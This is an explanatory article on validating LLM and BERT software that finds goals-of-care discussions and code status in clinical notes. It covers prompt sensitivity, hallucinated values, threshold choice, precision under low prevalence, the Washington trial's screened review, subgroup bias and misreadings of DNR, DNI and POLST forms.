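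The researchers then used the model to compare notes from before and after their hospital introduced a template, and found that the average score rose from 5.05 to 5.28. Narrative notes from the later period still averaged 5.05, so the rise came from the 17 percent of notes that used the template. The template may well have led clinicians to record more, but some of the rise could come from the scoring if a heading such as "Fears and worries" makes the model more likely to credit a nearly empty answer.

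### A recorded "no" and a silent note

Where the model version is named, those accuracy figures for goals-of-care detection and extraction all come from models released in 2024. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) used two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in versions dated March 2026, but instead of accuracy it measured how much the answers changed when the prompt was rephrased or the other model was used.

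The notes were discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the MIMIC-III database. Murin wrote three prompts for the same fields. One explained the task in prose, another required evidence before each answer, and the third was a questionnaire. Seventeen of the fields, including a goals-of-care discussion and a DNR or DNI status, allowed "yes", "no" or "not documented". Murin set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the choice of each word, to zero, so the differences between answers came from the prompts and models.

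With the smaller model and 6,500 notes, the disagreements between prompts on those 17 fields broke down as follows.

| The two answers | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

Most disagreements between prompts were about whether a note ruled something out ("no") or didn't mention it ("not documented"). When Murin merged these two answers, the number of disagreements fell from 24,523 to 7,688. The prompts rarely produced opposite answers.

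Some of this disagreement probably came from the prompts. For a palliative care consultation, the correct answer under the evidence-first prompt is "no" if the note mentions only a "palliative approach". Under the prose prompt, such a mention "does not count", which could mean either "no" or "not documented". Murin had also used an automated procedure to align the questionnaire with the other two prompts, which cut the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75, so three people who wrote their prompts separately would probably get less consistent answers.

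The example prompt for Ruth has a similar gap. Suppose her note contains only "Discussed CPR with Ruth. She chooses DNR/DNI." Under the prompt's definition this is not a goals-of-care discussion, so "yes" is wrong. The other two answers don't fit either, because the note addresses the subject and does not state that no discussion took place. Adding the value "code_status_only" would fix this.

Whether it is safe to merge "no" and "not documented" depends on the field. For a count of discussions, merging them usually does no harm, because neither answer adds to the count. A doctor may still want to know the difference, because "Goals of care not discussed today as Ruth was drowsy" is a reason to try again tomorrow, while a note that doesn't mention goals of care does not show whether anyone has tried.

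For DNR/DNI status, merging can hide a patient's stated choice:

| What the note contains | Natural answer to "DNR or DNI?" | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| "DNR/DNI" | Yes | Yes |
| "Full code" | No | Not yes |
| Nothing about code status | Not documented | Not yes |

A better design uses the names of the possible statuses instead of "no", as the example prompt does. Murin suggests another solution for such fields, which is to ask in a separate field whether the note addresses the subject.

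Murin's results for the two fields most relevant here were mixed. For goals-of-care discussions, the larger model raised the kappa between prompts by 0.16, but by less than 0.01 after "no" and silence were merged. The larger model seems mainly to have been more consistent in separating the two. Murin instead attributes the result to the prompts already disagreeing mainly about whether a discussion was present, but this seems less likely because most of the gain should then have survived the merging.

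The DNR/DNI field was among the four with the lowest agreement even with the larger model and merged answers, where the median kappa was 0.91. Confusion between "full code" and silence cannot explain the disagreement, since both become "not yes". The prompts must have produced different answers about whether the patient had a DNR or DNI status. Murin's definition excludes a status that people had only discussed, which may be hard to tell from an actual status in a summary of a long admission.

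Prompts can agree with each other and still be wrong. If all three prompts returned "DNR" because Ruth's note mentioned her sister's status, kappa would be perfect and every answer would be wrong. Murin had no human labels and also distinguishes agreement from accuracy. Comparing prompts is still useful, because low agreement means that another engineer's wording would give different data. A team can run the comparison on thousands of notes before anyone labels one, and then concentrate its labelling on the fields that changed most.

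Changing the model altered the answers more than changing the prompt did. When Murin used the same prompt with both sizes of GPT-5.4, the median kappa between the two models was 0.32 to 0.43, compared with nearly 0.7 between prompts on the same model. Merging "no" and "not documented" raised the agreement between models to about 0.7. A hospital's figures could therefore change when it switches models, even if its care stays the same. The hospital should record the exact model version it uses and repeat its accuracy test before switching.

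### Invented, missing and blocked answers

An LLM can produce a plausible detail that is not in the record. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool used in several Taiwanese hospitals, whose model sometimes generated an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the prompt and required nurses to confirm each handover note, but they considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. A hospital can also display code status orders directly, since they are already in a structured field and an LLM's paraphrase would add nothing.

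For free text, a program can check that each quotation appears in the note. Mukherjee and colleagues ran such a check on the evidence their models quoted. The program should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks but reject changed words, since "does not want intubation" and "does want intubation" differ by only one word. If the check fails, a person should look at the note.

A model can quote a note accurately and still give the wrong answer. For example, it might return "full code" for Ruth and quote "Her sister was full code", which describes someone else. The quotation would at least let a reader see the mistake in a few seconds. Agaronnik and colleagues calculated a "hallucination index" for false information and describe the average as low, but their lowest specificity was 32 percent, which shows that a model can make many false-positive errors without inventing much text.

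Missed passages are harder to notice because they produce no quotation to check. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, the models with an F1 above 70 percent found between 61 and 79 percent of the diagnoses that human readers had marked. The exact figures may not carry over to goals of care, because the study measured diagnoses and most of its models are now old. Some prompts, such as Murin's prose prompt, also include an instruction to prefer "not documented" to guessing. This should reduce false positives but could lose preferences that clinicians expressed indirectly. To measure the loss, a team has to read a random sample of notes for which the model returned "not documented".

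Sometimes the model returns no usable answer. In the care-home study, safety filters for violence or self-harm blocked three of 1,020 notes. Notes about goals of care might trigger such filters more often, since patients talk about dying and refusing life-sustaining treatment. A program must record a blocked note as a failure and send it to a person. If it entered "not documented" instead, it could miss the wishes of the patients who had spoken most plainly about death.

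Excluding unusable answers can also distort a test. Mukherjee and colleagues got no usable answer to about 4 percent of their questions and left those out of the main scores. This made little difference for most models, but one early Qwen model failed to give a usable answer 65 percent of the time. Its F1 was 58.7 percent with the failures excluded and 5.4 percent with them counted as errors.

### Long records, privacy and cost

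Most single notes fit within an LLM's input limit, but some do not. In the diagnosis study, GPT-4 gave no answer to 87 questions because three notes exceeded its limit. A complete record is much longer. Patients in the Washington pilot trial had an average of 31 notes each, which at the median note length is over 70,000 tokens per patient. Many newer models accept that much text, but they may still miss a single sentence in it or confuse two dates.

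It is usually safer to process each note separately and have an ordinary program combine the results. The program can attach the date, author and note type from the record system, so the model cannot get them wrong. If Ruth's March and April notes differ, the combined results will include both quotations with their dates. A summary of a whole record would depend on the model's ability to pick out current information, which Ekbote and colleagues did not test.

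Privacy affects which models a hospital can use. Providence runs its detector on the cloud platform of Epic, its record-system supplier, and Dana-Farber used a tool that meets the requirements of HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The National Institutes of Health researchers ran nearly all of their open models on their own computing cluster. This way, notes need not leave the institution, and no supplier can withdraw the model. Larger open models did better in their tests. Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 63.4 percent with 8 billion parameters and 71.2 percent with 70 billion. A hospital that can run only a very small model may therefore give up some accuracy for privacy.

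Removing names from notes before sending them elsewhere protects patients, but it can also remove the surrogate's name and telephone number, which an emergency doctor might need. This approach is therefore better suited to counting discussions than to preparing a summary for the bedside.

The software itself can be cheap. Suppose a hospital processes 100,000 notes of 2,400 tokens each, with 300 tokens of instructions and 100 tokens of output per note. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the 270 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would cost $320. Asking about three fields in three separate prompts would send every note three times and nearly triple the cost, but this may be worth the money because separate prompts are easier to test and revise.

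The Dana-Farber model was also faster, taking about seven seconds per note, compared with five to seven minutes for a person. At those rates, 100,000 notes would take the model about 194 hours if it processed one at a time, and a person at least 8,300 hours. But someone still has to check the results that will affect care. If the model flagged 7 percent of the notes and a reader spent one minute on each, checking them would take about 117 hours and probably cost more than running the model.

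## Measuring accuracy and choosing a threshold

A published accuracy score applies only to the notes, threshold and unit (passage, note or patient) used in the test. A hospital can often estimate how the same software would perform on its own notes, but it needs the sensitivity and specificity to do so, not just the F1 score.

### One classifier at two hospitals

Lee and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on 3,183 notes. It had a sensitivity of 82.3 percent and a specificity of 97.4 percent. Suppose two hospitals each run it on 10,000 notes. At the first, 21.6 percent of the notes contain a goals-of-care discussion, as in Lee and colleagues' deliberately chosen sample. At the second, 2.3 percent do, as in the inpatient notes that Uyeda and colleagues used.

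| | 21.6% of notes positive | 2.3% of notes positive |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a discussion | 2,160 | 230 |
| Discussions found | 1,778 | 189 |
| False alarms | 204 | 254 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 43% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The false alarms hardly change, because both hospitals have thousands of notes without a discussion. But the second hospital has far fewer real discussions to set against them. With π for the share of notes that are positive (the prevalence),

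positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

To reach a positive predictive value of 90 percent at the second hospital with the same sensitivity, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.8 percent, up from 97.4 percent. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 2.6 percent to about 0.2 percent.

Overall accuracy is even less useful when discussions are rare. At the second hospital the classifier labels 97.1 percent of notes correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would label 97.7 percent correctly. That program's negative predictive value, the share of its negative results that are correct, would also be 97.7 percent.

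These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, but they may not. For example, if a cancer centre's notes often mention palliative radiotherapy, more of their text will resemble a goals-of-care discussion, so the false-positive rate could be higher regardless of prevalence.

### ROC and precision-recall curves

Low precision is hard to see on an ROC curve, because the horizontal axis shows false alarms as a share of all the notes without a discussion. If there are thousands of those notes, even a small share is a lot to read. When finding 70 percent of the discussions, the word-count model tested by Uyeda and colleagues had a false-positive rate of about 8 percent, and their rule-based version had a rate of about 1.6 percent. These rates are less than seven percentage points apart on an ROC plot, but precision was 16.2 percent for the first and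 50.4 percent for the second. A precision-recall plot shows that 34-point gap, which is much closer to the difference a reader of the flagged notes would notice.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, make this argument for any task with few positive cases. They say ROC plots can be falsely reassuring because of an "intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity."

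A model with a larger area under the precision-recall curve isn't necessarily better. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that correcting any pair of neighbouring notes ranked in the wrong order raises the area under the ROC curve by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more if the pair is near the top.

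Suppose a model ranks ten notes, and the two that contain a goals-of-care discussion come second and tenth. The ROC area is 0.44, and the precision-recall area, calculated as the mean of the precision at each of those two notes, is 0.35.

| Change to the ranking | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Second place moves up to first | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Tenth place moves up to ninth | 0.50 | 0.36 |

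The first change is more useful to a team that will use only the highest-scoring notes. A team that wants to miss as few discussions as possible needs the lowest-scoring ones to move up, but the precision-recall area barely rises when they do. McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice of measure should depend on the consequences of each kind of error in the intended use, not on how rare the positives are. For a hospital that already knows roughly what sensitivity it needs, the most useful figure is the precision at that sensitivity.

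### The Washington trial

The larger Washington trial shows how a team can choose a threshold to suit its purpose. Lee and colleagues planned from the start to measure the trial's outcome with software, but they were still developing it when enrolment began in April 2020. They set their original target of 2,000 patients without allowing for the software's errors. By March 2021 they had enrolled 2,512 patients at three hospitals, exceeding the target to include more people with dementia. The patients were at least 80 years old, or at least 55 with a chronic life-limiting illness. Clinicians for half of the patients received an emailed guide suggesting a goals-of-care discussion. The outcome was whether a clinician documented such a discussion within 30 days.

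The trial produced 44,324 notes, which a program split into 2.64 million passages. To test the BERT model, four people read all 2,480 notes about 159 randomly selected patients without knowing whose clinicians had received the guide. They found goals-of-care discussions in 268 notes, belonging to 54 patients. Adjusted for the extra patients with dementia in this sample, these counts correspond to 12.2 percent of notes and 36.1 percent of patients.

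The researchers froze the model before testing it and chose how to measure the outcome before they could compare the two groups. Otherwise, they could have picked whichever threshold produced the larger effect.

The table gives the model's performance at the thresholds that came closest to 70, 80 and 90 percent sensitivity. Lee and colleagues chose the thresholds separately for notes and patients, so the first row for notes and the first row for patients have different thresholds.

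| Unit | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 70.1% | 98.1% | 83.6% | 95.9% | 0.76 |
| Note | 79.9% | 94.5% | 66.9% | 97.1% | 0.73 |
| Note | 89.7% | 88.1% | 51.0% | 98.4% | 0.65 |
| Patient | 70.0% | 92.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 0.77 |
| Patient | 79.4% | 91.0% | 83.3% | 88.6% | 0.81 |
| Patient | 89.5% | 69.5% | 62.3% | 92.1% | 0.73 |

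The area under the ROC curve was lower for patients (0.924) than for notes (0.962), partly because one high-scoring note is enough to cause a false alarm for a patient.

The area under the precision-recall curve rose instead, from 0.824 for notes to 0.879 for patients. The proportion of patients who are positive is about three times the proportion of notes that are positive, which raises precision. Positive patients are also easier to find, because each had about five positive notes on average and the model needs to recognise only one.

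A patient-level score can also count a mistake as a success. Suppose the model misses Ruth's goals-of-care conversation but flags the line about her palliative radiotherapy. She counts as a true positive because she did have a conversation, although the model would show her doctor the wrong passage.

### What one more discussion costs

Lowering the threshold finds more discussions and raises more false alarms, but not in a fixed ratio. For 1,000 patients like those in the trial, moving from 70 to 79 percent sensitivity would find about 34 more patients with a discussion and add about 12 false alarms. Moving from 79 to 90 percent would find another 36 patients and add about 137 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

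Some common measures have a fixed trade-off between false alarms and missed cases built in. F1 can be written as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, so it gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed case. The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If 2.3 percent of notes are positive, maximising it means accepting up to about 42 extra false alarms to find one more discussion, a trade-off that few people who choose a threshold this way have deliberately chosen.

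Net benefit requires the team to choose the number. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives the formula

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where N is the number of patients and t/(1 − t) is the cost of a false alarm relative to the value of a true positive. If a team would accept nine false alarms to find one more patient, t is 0.1 and each false alarm costs one ninth of a true positive. The next table applies three such choices to the patient-level results above. The largest value in each row indicates the best of the three thresholds.

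| The team's view of the errors | t | 70% sensitivity | 79% sensitivity | 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One miss is as bad as nine false alarms | 0.1 | 0.248 | 0.280 | 0.301 |
| A miss and a false alarm are equally bad | 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.229 | 0.128 |
| One false alarm is as bad as four misses | 0.8 | 0.069 | 0.057 | −0.457 |

The best threshold differs in each row, although the model and patients are the same. The first row might suit a team whose staff will check every result. The last row might suit a program that cancels a reminder to talk with the patient whenever it finds a discussion, because a false alarm could mean that nobody has the conversation. In the last row, the most sensitive threshold has a negative net benefit, so having no software would be better than using that threshold.

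The team should use labelled notes to find the score cut-off that corresponds to t. A score of 0.1 doesn't necessarily mean that 10 percent of the notes with that score contain a discussion, so t itself is a safe cut-off only if someone has checked that the scores behave like probabilities.

### How errors hide a real effect

In a trial, errors also make the difference between the groups look smaller. If *p* is the true share of patients with a documented discussion, the software will report

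observed share = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The first part is the discussions it finds, and the second is the false alarms. Write this out for two groups with true shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, subtract one from the other, and the constant terms cancel:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

The factor in front is the Youden index again. At its highest patient-level F1, the Washington model had a sensitivity of 82.5 percent and a specificity of 89.2 percent, so the factor is 0.717. If the guide raised the true rate from 33.5 to 38.9 percent, the software would report a rise from about 34.8 to 38.7 percent, and the true difference of 5.4 percentage points would appear as 3.9.

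That loss raises the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect from 5.4 points with perfect measurement to 7.6 points. "Reliably" means with 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. Dividing 5.4 by 0.717 gives 7.5, but the full calculation by Lee and colleagues gives 7.6 because the observed shares are slightly closer to 50 percent, where chance variation is greater. The number of patients needed grows with the square of this increase, so detecting a 5.4-point difference despite the measurement error would take nearly twice as many patients.

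The formula also allows a hospital to correct a count:

*p* = (observed share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction can be large. If only 5 percent of a hospital's patients had a documented discussion, this model would flag about 14 percent, because false alarms among the other 95 percent would outnumber the discussions it correctly identified. But the correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. An observed share of 35 percent implies a true share of 34 percent if specificity is 89.2 percent, but 30 percent if specificity is 85 percent.

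All of this assumes the software makes errors at the same rates in both groups. If the intervention changes how clinicians write their notes, as in the earlier keyword example, errors can create a false difference between the groups instead of hiding a real one.

### Manual review, software alone, or both

Lee and colleagues compared three ways to measure the outcome.

| | Full manual review | Model alone | Screened human review |
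|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-level sensitivity | Treated as 100% | 82.5% | 92.6% (estimated) |
| Patient-level specificity | Treated as 100% | 89.2% | Treated as 100% |
| Smallest difference detectable with 80% power | 5.4 points | 7.6 points | 5.7 points |
| Hours of reading | About 3,000 | None | 34.3 |

Full manual review would have cost about $195,000 at the researchers' rate of $65 an hour. Three people working three hours a day each would have needed 67 weeks. The researchers chose screened human review, in which people read the passages the model selected.

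The researchers set the threshold low. The model flagged 22,187 passages, less than 1 percent of the total, but these came from 1,957 of the 2,512 patients. The flags would have been useless as a final result, since they implied that 78 percent of patients had a goals-of-care discussion, but there were few enough passages for people to check. Three research coordinators read them in random order, without knowing which group the patient was in, and stopped reading about a patient once they had confirmed one discussion. They finished after 7,494 passages, at an average of about 16 seconds each.

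As with a keyword search, human review can't recover what the screen missed. It can even find fewer of the right patients than the model alone at the same threshold. In the lucky-mistake example, a reader would correctly reject the line about radiotherapy, and Ruth would go from a true positive to a missed case. Lee and colleagues therefore warn that a team has to estimate the sensitivity of the whole procedure instead of using the model's.

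The sensitivity estimate of 92.6 percent is also uncertain because the sample had only 54 positive patients. It corresponds to finding 50 of them, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82 to 97 percent. Reaching 100 percent in the same sample would have required people to check about 1.2 million passages instead of the predicted 8,500, because the model couldn't distinguish the wording of the last few discussions from ordinary clinical text.

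The choice probably affected the trial's conclusion. Clinicians documented a discussion with 34.5 percent of patients in the intervention group and 30.4 percent in the usual-care group, an adjusted difference of 4.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.4 to 7.8). With the model alone, the expected difference would have been about 3.2 points, and an interval of the same width would have included zero. The researchers might have reported that the guide had no clear effect.

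Adding the 34.3 hours to the 491 hours of labelling and more than 500 hours of software development gives a total of over 1,000 hours. Manual reviewers could also have stopped at each patient's first discussion, which Lee and colleagues estimate would have taken about 2,000 hours. Compared with that estimate, screening roughly halved the work in the first trial. A second trial at the same hospitals could save much more, although the team should still label some new notes to check that the model works.

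### Other hospitals, other patients and later years

The tests of the Washington model used only one health system's records, but a study from trauma care gives some idea of how accuracy can change elsewhere. *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* used BERT to assign injury codes to patients. Accuracy fell from 90 percent on the original test data to 71 percent on 244 patients from an emergency centre in Chongqing, and F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.68. The share of wrong answers nearly tripled, though the paper describes the decrease as slight and the result as satisfactory. Injury coding is a different task with dozens of possible answers, so accuracy may not fall by the same amount for goals of care.

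A second hospital needs about 140 patients with a documented discussion to estimate a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within five points either way. If 36 percent of patients have one, that means reading the records of about 385 people, which would take nearly 500 hours at the Washington team's pace. Reading separate samples of flagged and unflagged notes, as in the earlier keyword example, can reduce the work. Lee and colleagues also recommend looking for more efficient sampling methods.

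Testing for differences between groups of patients is harder still. The supplement by Lee and colleagues gives the make-up of each set of patients.

| | Training (150 patients) | Trial (2,512) | Validation (159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 77% | 70% | 59% |
| Black | 13% | 13% | 23% |
| Asian | 1% | 12% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Dementia | 4% | 11% | 50% |
| Cancer with poor prognosis | 17% | 24% | 19% |

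The training set included two Asian patients and six with dementia. The validation set was more varied, but if its Black patients had documented discussions at the overall rate of 34 percent, only about 12 of them would have had one. If the model found 11 of those 12, its sensitivity for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 99 percent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly examine this kind of bias.

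The supplement's table of patient characteristics does not include language, which could matter a good deal because a clinician who spoke through an interpreter may record a shorter account in different words. Diagnosis can also affect the wording. Clinicians usually talk with a surrogate when a patient has advanced dementia, so a model trained mostly on notes about patients who spoke for themselves may miss some of the wording in those notes.

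Error rates that differ between patient groups do the most damage in observational research. In *Predictors of Documented Goals-of-Care Discussion for Hospitalized Patients With Chronic Illness*, Uyeda, Lee and colleagues studied which patients have these discussions and when. Suppose a similar study used a model with 95 percent specificity for everyone, but 90 percent sensitivity for English speakers and 75 percent for other patients. If 30 percent of each group had a documented discussion, the model would identify one for 30.5 percent of English speakers and 26 percent of other patients. The researchers could then publish a disparity in care that came entirely from the model's difference in sensitivity.

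Randomization protects a trial's overall result from this problem because each arm has a similar mix of patients, but it protects comparisons between subgroups less well. In the Washington trial, the guide raised documentation by 10.2 points among patients from racial and ethnic minorities and by 1.6 points among non-Hispanic White patients. Curtis, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention to promote communication about goals of care for hospitalized patients*, list unequal model performance among the trial's limitations, but it is unlikely to explain much of this gap. Human readers removed the false alarms, so the observed effect is roughly the true effect multiplied by the model's sensitivity. To produce the whole gap, the model would have had to find more than six times as large a share of the discussions among minority patients as among White patients. Chance is a more likely contributor,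 since the confidence intervals of the two estimates overlap.

Selecting a model by its precision-recall area can also widen performance differences between groups. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5 percent and 1 percent positive cases, and repeatedly chose the change that most improved the precision-recall area for both groups combined. The group with more positives benefited most, and in the more realistic version of the simulation, performance for the other group got worse. Choosing by ROC area improved performance for both. On real data, the results were mixed when the groups had similar positive rates and clearer when the rates were far apart. If one group of patients rarely has documented discussions, a team should compare candidate models on that group separately.

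Performance can also drift gradually, which is harder to notice than the sudden effect of a new template. Suppose the share of patients flagged rises from 35 to 38 percent in a year. With the Washington model's accuracy, this could mean that the true rate rose by about four points, or that it stayed the same while specificity fell from 89 to 85 percent. Labelling a fresh sample of records every few months would help distinguish between these explanations.

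Few published studies describe detectors in routine use. Zaidi and colleagues count six studies of communication and documentation that reached prospective clinical deployment, but these include programs in which a model prompts staff to start a conversation, which is a different task from finding one in the notes.

### Counting patients and caring for one

A threshold can give an accurate overall count even when the model misclassifies many patients. Suppose about 842 of the 2,512 trial patients (33.5 percent) had a documented discussion. At the threshold with the highest F1, the Washington model would miss about 147 of them and falsely flag about 180 others, misclassifying about 327 people in total. The count would still be about 875, or 34.8 percent, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

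If Ruth is one of the 147, her doctor sees an empty result and may conclude that nobody has asked Ruth what she wants. A false alarm about another patient doesn't help her doctor. A trial can correct its total for known error rates, but that doesn't identify which patients the model got wrong.

Even screened human review is designed for counting. The Washington readers stopped at the first confirmed discussion because the trial needed only a yes or no. If Ruth told one doctor in April that she did not want a breathing machine and told another two weeks later that she would accept one for a few days, readers following this procedure would find the first conversation and not read the second.

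A search for one patient can use a lower threshold than a trial, since the doctor has only one record to read. At the Washington screening threshold, each patient had about nine flagged passages, which would take two or three minutes to read at the coordinators' pace. To miss fewer conversations, a hospital might reasonably lower the threshold until its doctors see 20 or 30 passages per patient, with the latest first. Applied to 100,000 patients, that lower threshold would produce two or three million passages.

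### A checklist for reading a validation study

1. What did the researchers count as a discussion, and did code status alone qualify?
2. Did the human readers label the notes without seeing the software's answers, and how often did they agree on the positive ones?
3. How did the researchers choose the notes, and what share were positive? If that share is higher than in your hospital, recalculate the positive predictive value with your own.
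4. Does the score apply to passages, notes or patients?
5. Did the researchers fix the threshold before testing, or report the best result from every possible threshold?
6. How many different patients with a discussion were in the test set? Fifty positive notes from five patients are much weaker evidence than 50 from 50.
7. Could notes about the same patient have been in both the training and test sets? If so, the model may have recognised repeated text.
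8. Did anyone read records that the software had not flagged? Without this, the study can't estimate sensitivity.
9. Did the researchers test the software at another hospital, on later notes, and separately by race, language and diagnosis, with enough positive patients in each group?
10. If people checked the software's results, does the reported sensitivity describe the whole procedure or only the model?
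11. Did the study test the software for the job you have in mind, such as counting discussions or finding one patient's wishes, and at a threshold that suits it?

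## Reading code status correctly

Software can find every mention of code status in a record and still report something the patient never chose. Each term specifies less than people tend to assume, and the surrounding words can change its meaning.

### What each term instructs

| Term | What it tells staff to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full code | Attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), including chest compressions, electric shocks and a breathing tube | Whether anyone asked the patient |
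| DNR | Do not attempt CPR if the heart or breathing stops | All treatment before that point, including intensive care |
| DNI | Do not put a tube into the windpipe | Oxygen, a breathing mask and other treatment |
| Partial code | Attempt some parts of resuscitation but not others | Any part the order doesn't list |
| Comfort care | Treat symptoms instead of trying to prolong life | Whether a particular treatment, such as an antibiotic, would add to comfort |

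A POLST form deals with cardiac arrest and other emergencies separately. On National POLST's model form (2025), Section A applies only when the patient has no pulse and is not breathing, and the choice is "Yes CPR" or "No CPR". Section B applies when the patient has a pulse or is breathing. It offers full treatments, selective treatments (which avoid intensive care and a ventilator if possible) and comfort-focused treatments. A patient who chooses "No CPR" may choose any option in Section B, but one who chooses "Yes CPR" must choose full treatments. Section C is for other orders, such as those about dialysis, and Section D covers feeding tubes.

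The American College of Emergency Physicians says in its *Guidelines for Emergency Physicians on the Interpretation of Portable Medical Orders* (2017, revised 2023) that a patient can reasonably refuse CPR yet accept intensive care, or a breathing tube for failing lungs. CPR may have little chance of helping that patient, while earlier treatment could help a good deal. The reverse, asking for CPR without intubation, is contradictory because resuscitation normally includes a breathing tube. Software should therefore never infer DNI, or any other refusal, from DNR alone.

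Doctors sometimes draw that inference themselves. *Association Between Do Not Resuscitate/Do Not Intubate Orders and Emergency Medicine Residents' Decision Making* (2019) reports a nationwide survey of 303 emergency medicine residents, who are doctors in specialist training. They read four cases of serious illness, with the patients' code statuses swapped between two versions of the survey. Residents were less willing to offer DNR/DNI patients three kinds of care that a DNR/DNI order does not refuse: dialysis (79.3 percent of DNR/DNI cases versus 98.0 percent of full-code cases), surgical consultation (78.7 versus 94.2 percent), and intensive care (89.9 versus 99.0 percent). MDedge's *DNRs affect residents' patient care decisions* describes a similar result among 553 internal medicine residents.

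Both surveys used hypothetical cases, so they don't show how often real patients lose treatment this way. But they are a good reason not to display "DNR" by itself. "No CPR; other treatment not stated" takes little more space and is harder to misread.

### Orders, forms and notes as evidence

A hospital order is the best evidence of what staff should do in an arrest, but it is weaker evidence of what the patient wants, because hospitals generally treat people as full code until someone enters a different order. A POLST form is also an order, but a clinician and the patient or surrogate must sign it, and it has optional boxes for recording who took part in the discussion. A progress note does not instruct the resuscitation team, but it may be the only record of the patient's reasons or conditions.

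Every copy of the national form has "Attempt Resuscitation" and "Do Not Attempt Resuscitation" printed on it, so a program that extracts the words from a scan without reading the tick boxes will find both. It could also mislabel an emergency contact as a surrogate, although, according to the form, listing someone as a contact gives that person no legal authority.

A blank section should stay blank in the extracted data. Under the national form, an incomplete section "creates no presumption about patient's preferences", and staff should provide standard care. ACEP Now notes that states differ on what a blank section requires, so a rule written for one state may be wrong in another.

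Blank sections are common on POLST forms. University at Buffalo (2016) describes a study of 100 forms that patients brought to an emergency department in New York, where the equivalent form is called MOLST. Sixty-nine had at least one blank section. *Decisions by Default* (2018) reports the same percentage. It also reports that 14 percent of patients chose hospital transfer, intravenous fluids or antibiotics, which seemed to contradict their request for comfort measures only.

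Some of those choices may have been deliberate, since a patient might want antibiotics for a painful infection. The researchers also counted intubation as contradicting DNR, although ACEP considers that combination reasonable. Software that changed such a form to make it consistent could erase a deliberate choice.

Code status is also often inconsistent across the parts of a hospital record. For *Frequency and clinical relevance of inconsistent code status documentation* (2015), a researcher checked five places in the records of 187 patients at three Toronto hospitals in 2010 and 2011: progress notes, physician orders, nursing-care plans, the residents' electronic handover lists, and a DNR sheet at the front of the chart.

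| Code status across the record | Patients |
|---|---|
| Complete and consistent | 38 (20%) |
| Missing everywhere | 27 (14%) |
| Inconsistent, but unlikely to change the response to an arrest | 84 (45%) |
| Inconsistent in a way that could change the response | 38 (20%) |

For most patients in the last group, one place had DNR and another was blank. Only four had DNR in one place and full code in another. A blank was still dangerous because staff who saw no DNR entry would assume they should resuscitate. Seven of the ten patients receiving comfort measures were in the last group.

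Progress notes gave a code status for 48 percent of the patients, while the handover lists gave one for 69 percent. Software that read the notes alone would have found no code status for more than half of the patients. The hospital with electronic orders had more consistent records than the other two, and many hospitals have changed systems since 2011, so the rates are probably out of date. But any hospital that keeps code status in several unconnected places can have the same problem.

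### Six phrases that are easy to misread

In each of these invented phrases, software could find the right words and still return the wrong status.

| Phrase in the note | Likely misreading | What the phrase supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Full code, not yet addressed with patient." | The patient chose full code | The default applies and nobody has asked |
| "Discussed DNR. Wants to think about it overnight." | DNR | The patient is undecided, so the existing order stands |
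| "DNR suspended for hip surgery, review in recovery." | DNR is in force, or the patient has withdrawn it | Staff have paused the order for a limited time |
| "Would try the ventilator for a few days if this is treatable." | Accepts a ventilator | Accepts one for a limited time and under one condition |
| "Daughter doesn't think she would want CPR." | The patient refuses CPR | The daughter believes the patient would refuse |
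| "Living will: no life support if terminally ill." | DNR | The patient has a preference about a future illness |

Negation rules won't solve this, because most of these phrases express a default, a delay, a pause, a condition or another person's opinion rather than a denial.

Counting a default code status as a choice would make it seem that nearly every patient had stated a preference. *Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment*, a study of seriously ill older patients, found that almost half had an order or treatment that conflicted with the goal their surrogate had chosen. Most often, the patient was full code although the surrogate wanted comfort care or an intermediate level of treatment. The researchers suggest that in many of these cases, no one had held the discussion needed to change the default.

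Software that extracts code status needs a separate value for undecided patients. If it returns "DNR" after a first conversation, staff could withhold CPR from someone who has not refused it. If it returns "full code" without mentioning the conversation, the next doctor won't know that the patient is still deciding.

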